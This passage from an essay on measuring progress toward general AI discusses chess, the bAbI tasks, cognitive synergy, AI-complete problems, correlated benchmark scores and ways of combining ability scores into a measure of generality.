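Chess is a good test of the premise because researchers treated it as a first step. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about more complex animals. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces how the idea spread. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Computer Chess*, from Dr. Dobb's, proposed computer chess as a general way to measure how far AI was from its goals.

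Chess attracted effort partly because progress in it was easy to measure. The rules are exact, and players already had a rating system, so programmers could show steady improvement in numbers. Researchers who worked on language had nothing comparable.

Most chess programs used minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and rates the positions at the end of each line. It works backward from these ratings, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. A faster computer can look further ahead, so it plays better. In 1997 Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns, according to research that Ensmenger cites.

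Simon predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty. Deep Blue fulfilled the first prediction about thirty years late, but it could only play chess. The second prediction did not come true soon afterward, which suggests that chess was not a step toward general intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies. Ensmenger argues that minimax was of limited use for other problems and that winning tournaments distracted researchers from more general methods. If so, progress in chess may have delayed progress toward AGI.

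The board game Go is a more hopeful example. It has too many possible moves for brute-force search, and when Ensmenger wrote, some researchers hoped that work on Go would lead to more general methods. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using neural networks trained partly on games the program had played against itself. AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue, but reinforcement learning, one of its main methods, now helps train language models to reason. A narrow system's methods can contribute to general systems, even if its score doesn't indicate whether they will.

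### Twenty kinds of toy question

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook, 2015) introduced 20 kinds of simple question, known as the bAbI tasks, intended as first steps toward a machine that could converse. A simulated world generated short stories from a vocabulary of about 150 words, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, Bob goes to the kitchen, and the system has to say where the football is. Other tasks involve counting, simple deduction, finding a route, or explaining why a character did something. An adult who can read the language could answer every question correctly.

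Specialised systems that could not hold a conversation soon mastered these tasks. Nine months after the tasks came out, Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, reported near-perfect accuracy in all 20 categories. They had designed separate parts for encoding the facts and for reasoning about them. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, then used a network that updated a handful of memory cells after every sentence, so that one cell might track Mary and another the ball. With 10,000 training examples per task, it averaged 0.5% errors and stayed within the 5% limit for passing on every task.

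Weston and colleagues claimed only that a system must be able to do these tasks before it can converse. If they were right, a system that fails the tasks isn't ready to converse, but passing them doesn't show how much a system still lacks. They also wanted developers to try the same system on real-world tasks afterwards.

Later results cast doubt even on this modest claim. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports that a late version of GPT-3 got 80% of the bAbI questions right after seeing a few examples, and 86% when it wrote out its reasoning. The specialised networks scored well above that, although GPT-3 was far better at conversation, so ranking them by bAbI score would have given the wrong order for progress toward a machine that can converse. Even the best result relied on a specialised part. GPT-3 translated the stories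 into logical statements, which were passed to a separate logic program, and the combination got all but two answers right.

*Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) combined skills that the original bAbI tasks tested separately, to find what those tasks had missed. For example, one task requires tracking an object and another requires working out whom "he" refers to. A combined story might say that John picked up the apple and then "he" went to the kitchen, and ask where the apple is. Among models that had scored above 99% on the original tasks, accuracy fell by 50–80% for networks designed for bAbI and by 30–50% for models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text. More varied training data helped, but accuracy on the complex combinations stayed below 70%.

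Both kinds of model scored nearly 100% on the original tasks, so those tasks couldn't show the difference between them. The combined tasks ranked models similarly to SQuAD, a widely used test of reading comprehension, while the original tasks ranked them very differently. This suggests that checking whether a system can combine skills it learned separately is a better way to look for generality than asking harder questions of the same kind.

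### Whether today's models escape the fallacy

Unlike Deep Blue, today's leading models already show some generality. The same GPT-6 Astra that won nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games also solved the hardest FrontierMath problems, without being rebuilt in between. Developers have also used much the same general method since GPT-3, training large networks on text and then training them further. In that sense, their progress looks more like scaling up a method that could reach general intelligence than improving one that can't.

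Mitchell wrote in 2021 that charades required abilities far beyond anything AI could do, and that common sense was still the unexpected obstacle. Language models have since become much better at answering everyday questions about people and objects. This weakens Dreyfus's case that common sense would block any progress, though his logical point still applies to whatever the models can't do. For example, GPT-5 can't store new long-term memories. If that ability requires a different method, a better score in mathematics would not bring a system any closer to having it.

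### Intelligence that needs all its parts

In 2011, Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that partial progress toward AGI might be impossible to test because human-level intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", meaning that its parts work only in combination. In their simplified example, a system with all ten necessary parts has human-level intelligence, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

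For example, if a system's performance is the product of its parts' performance, and each of ten parts works at 90% of the human level, the whole system works at 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the human level.

| Level of each of the ten parts | Average of the parts | Whole system, if the parts multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

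Even if the parts improved steadily, a test of the whole system would show almost no progress for most of the period and then a sudden jump.

Goertzel and Wigmore added a second assumption, that a simple program made for a single task will do better on it than an unfinished AGI, and called the result "tricky" cognitive synergy. Their reason was that a part that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions are true, no intermediate test can work, because narrow programs will always beat an unfinished AGI on it. They acknowledged that they had not proved any of this and said they would be happy if somebody found a good test.

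The hypothesis also suited its proposers, who were building an AGI system called OpenCog. They concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI system may be as useless as two-thirds of a brain. If that is true, a project with two-thirds of the right parts would look just like one with the wrong parts, and there would be no reason to keep funding either without other evidence.

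One finding that would count against tricky synergy is a general but incomplete system that beats specialised programs at their own tasks, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. The best specialised entries in that benchmark's preview competition had scored under 13%. Another such finding is an incomplete system that is already useful, such as the agents at OpenAI that complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A defender of tricky synergy could reply that language models are narrow systems that cover a very wide range of tasks, but it is hard to see what "narrow" would mean if it included them.

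Brain injuries are also evidence against the strict version. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953 but kept a normal IQ. Some abilities do seem to need many parts, though. In a comment on the 2011 post, Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, found the synergy idea familiar because abilities such as planning depend on several mental processes at once. A test can therefore show that a patient plans badly without showing which process has failed.

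A weaker version could still be true of current systems. One missing ability, such as learning from experience on the job, might hold back performance on a large share of work. If so, adding it should raise scores on many seemingly unrelated tasks at once, which researchers could check.

### Milestones and the coffee test

Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, were more optimistic about measuring partial progress in their 2012 roadmap. They placed milestones between infancy and adulthood on a map of human development. These included learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, working through the grade-school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, and taking part in a high-school class. Another milestone, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a robot to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

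The roadmap lists 14 areas of competence, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction. It puts them in no particular order because research groups developed abilities in different orders, and the researchers didn't want to favour one approach. As a rough guide, they suggested that a system that did well on varied tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several of the settings, would show interesting progress. Covering half would show very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that AGI was almost there.

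That reading conflicts with cognitive synergy, which implies that a system with half the abilities might be almost useless. Goertzel's two papers also differ on the coffee test. In 2011 he and Wigmore listed it among tests that many researchers would expect a narrow system to beat, while the roadmap calls it extremely difficult to cheat on. Both views were guesses, and as Goertzel and Wigmore noted, the only way to find out whether a narrow method can pass such a test is for many people to try hard for a long time.

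Adams and colleagues warned of another risk, the "big switch statement". A developer could write a separate program for each task and add a switch that selects the right one, much like the IQ-test machine that Legg and Hutter imagined. They proposed using broad families of tasks that include learning, in settings that developers can't fully know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They acknowledged that the list of areas was incomplete and that there was no obvious way to turn it into a precise measure.

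### Problems that only a general system could solve

Solving a single problem would be enough to show general intelligence if only a general system could solve it. Researchers call such problems "AI-complete", by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) calls the Turing test AI-complete because an interrogator can put any AI problem to the machine as a question.

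The analogy is loose. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because they have an exact definition of NP, but nobody has an exact definition of the problems that need intelligence. The argument about the Turing test also holds only if the interrogator might ask anything. In the games that GPT-4.5 won, interrogators had five minutes and mostly made small talk, so a machine could win without being able to solve most of the problems they could have asked about. A conversation over text also can't test whether a machine can do physical tasks, such as making coffee.

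So far, researchers have mostly learned which problems aren't AI-complete. Simon thought chess went to the core of human thought, but a search program won at it. The bAbI paper had "AI-complete" in its title, though it presented its tasks only as prerequisites. A problem that no narrow system has solved may be AI-complete, or a narrow system may eventually solve it with a clever shortcut, and we can't tell which from its difficulty.

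### Intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems

Some researchers avoid the question of whether harder problems lead to intelligence by defining intelligence as the ability to solve them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) assesses this definition along with five others. The definition is simple, widely used, and close to how AI researchers already judge progress, since a benchmark is a collection of problems. It also has some support from psychology. A meta-analysis that Chen cites found an average correlation of 0.43 between people's scores on intelligence tests and on tests of complex problem-solving.

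That correlation is moderate. Its square is 0.18, so one score accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the other. Even among people, the two kinds of test seem to measure largely different things, although measurement error in both tests probably lowers the correlation.

Chen considers the vagueness of the word "complex" the definition's most significant flaw. As Chen uses the word, a task's complexity varies with who is doing it, so it is really difficulty. A further objection, that the definition rewards specialists, bears more directly on the sixth premise. A system may rate highly for solving a few very complex problems even if, like Deep Blue and AlphaGo, it can do nothing else. The definition gives no way to compare such a system with one that solves a wide range of easier problems, or to rate a system that does better on complex problems than on simple ones.

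One could repair the definition by requiring a wide range of problems, as Legg and Hutter do. But the definition would then depend much more on breadth and less on complexity. A person who solves one extraordinary problem may well be intelligent in other ways, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Whether the same is true of machines has to be established by evidence rather than by definition.

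Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark can represent general ability. They compared benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Any set of problems is finite, and its designers choose what goes in. A benchmark's name can hide these limits, since a system can beat people on a test named after reading comprehension or language understanding without having that ability. Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined for program names such as "UNDERSTAND".

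A finite sample can represent a much larger population if it is drawn at random, as when a poll of a thousand people represents a whole country. But nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from, and test designers favour tasks that are easy to write down and score. Raji and colleagues are therefore right about any single benchmark, though a large and varied collection could still provide useful evidence.

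### A common factor in the scores

The best evidence for the sixth premise is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does better than average on the rest, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, g, explains this. If AI systems had a similar factor, a higher score in mathematics would be evidence of greater ability in other areas.

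In the comments under the 2011 post, Goertzel doubted that correlations between human abilities would hold for AI. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved such analogies at the time had none. That was a fair description of narrow programs, but it fits current models much less well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted a model's other scores from only five, and Zhang and colleagues needed little more than one number.

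Shared scale could produce such correlations without a general ability of the kind psychologists propose. Larger models that learn from more data tend to be better at everything, just as older children have both larger feet and larger vocabularies. If scores on two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with the amount of computing used in training, and are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Giving every model the same preparation, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect, because the larger models stay larger. A better check would compare models of the same size that had the same amount of training.

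Training data and test formats are other possible causes. Chen points out that a model may do better on an IQ test because its training data contained similar material, even if another model is more capable in other ways. Preparing models for many popular benchmarks could also make scores rise together. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a shared format makes rankings agree.

If making a model larger improves its mathematics, coding and reading together, then a rise in its mathematics score is a sign of broader progress. The score is weaker evidence of this when a developer raises it by training mainly on mathematics. Equal gains on the same hard problems could therefore indicate broad progress in one model and much narrower progress in another.

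The correlations also can't reveal an ability that every tested model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test of storing new memories, their scores don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. The remaining tests would still show a strong common factor, with no sign that something was missing. The data are therefore evidence against Goertzel's doubt that machine abilities are correlated, but they can't rule out his idea that a missing part limits the whole system.

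### Measuring breadth directly

Researchers can test many abilities and combine the results instead of inferring breadth from success on hard problems. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates performance separately from generality. An "emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as AGI at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue a virtuoso narrow system and ChatGPT an emerging AGI.

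This deals with the chess problem, because a system can't move from the narrow column to the general one just by getting better at chess. But applying the phrase "most tasks" requires a list of tasks, and the proposal didn't specify which tasks to include.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems by adding up their points for ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, vision, speed, mathematics and memory. GPT-4 got 27 points and GPT-5 got 57. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that describes a system by its strengths and weaknesses across abilities such as attention, learning and social cognition, without combining them into a total.

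How one combines ability scores can matter as much as how one measures the abilities. In a hypothetical example, two systems are each rated from 0 to 10 on ten abilities. System A scores 6 on all ten, while system B scores 10 on six of them and 0 on the other four.

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 60 | 60 |
| Count the abilities at 5 or above | 10 | 6 |
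| Take the weakest | 6 | 0 |
| Multiply them and take the tenth root | 6 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a total, which gives A and B the same score. Under a rule like the one in "Levels of AGI", both could count as general, since six out of ten is most. Anyone who believes in cognitive synergy should prefer one of the rules in the last two rows. GPT-5 would score zero under those rules because of its long-term memory, which seems too harsh for a model that many people found useful. But a plain total seems too generous, since a person who couldn't remember anything from one day to the next would struggle in nearly any job. Choosing a rule means guessing how far one ability can make up for the lack of another, and so far there is little evidence about that.

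A profile avoids this choice, but all three proposals still need a scale of difficulty within each ability. "Levels of AGI" and the framework of Burnell and colleagues base theirs on human performance, comparing a system with skilled adults or with a broader sample. Like any ranking by human performance, these scales depend on who is in the sample, and the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile needn't equal the step from the 90th to the 99th. They also can't separate two systems that both outperform everyone.

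Hendrycks and colleagues set the top of their scale at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 reached that level in mathematics in 2025. If such a system went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis, its score would not rise, though it could gain up to ten points by learning to remember what its user told it last week. A higher ceiling would give credit for the proof, but someone would then have to decide how many points the proof should earn relative to memory.
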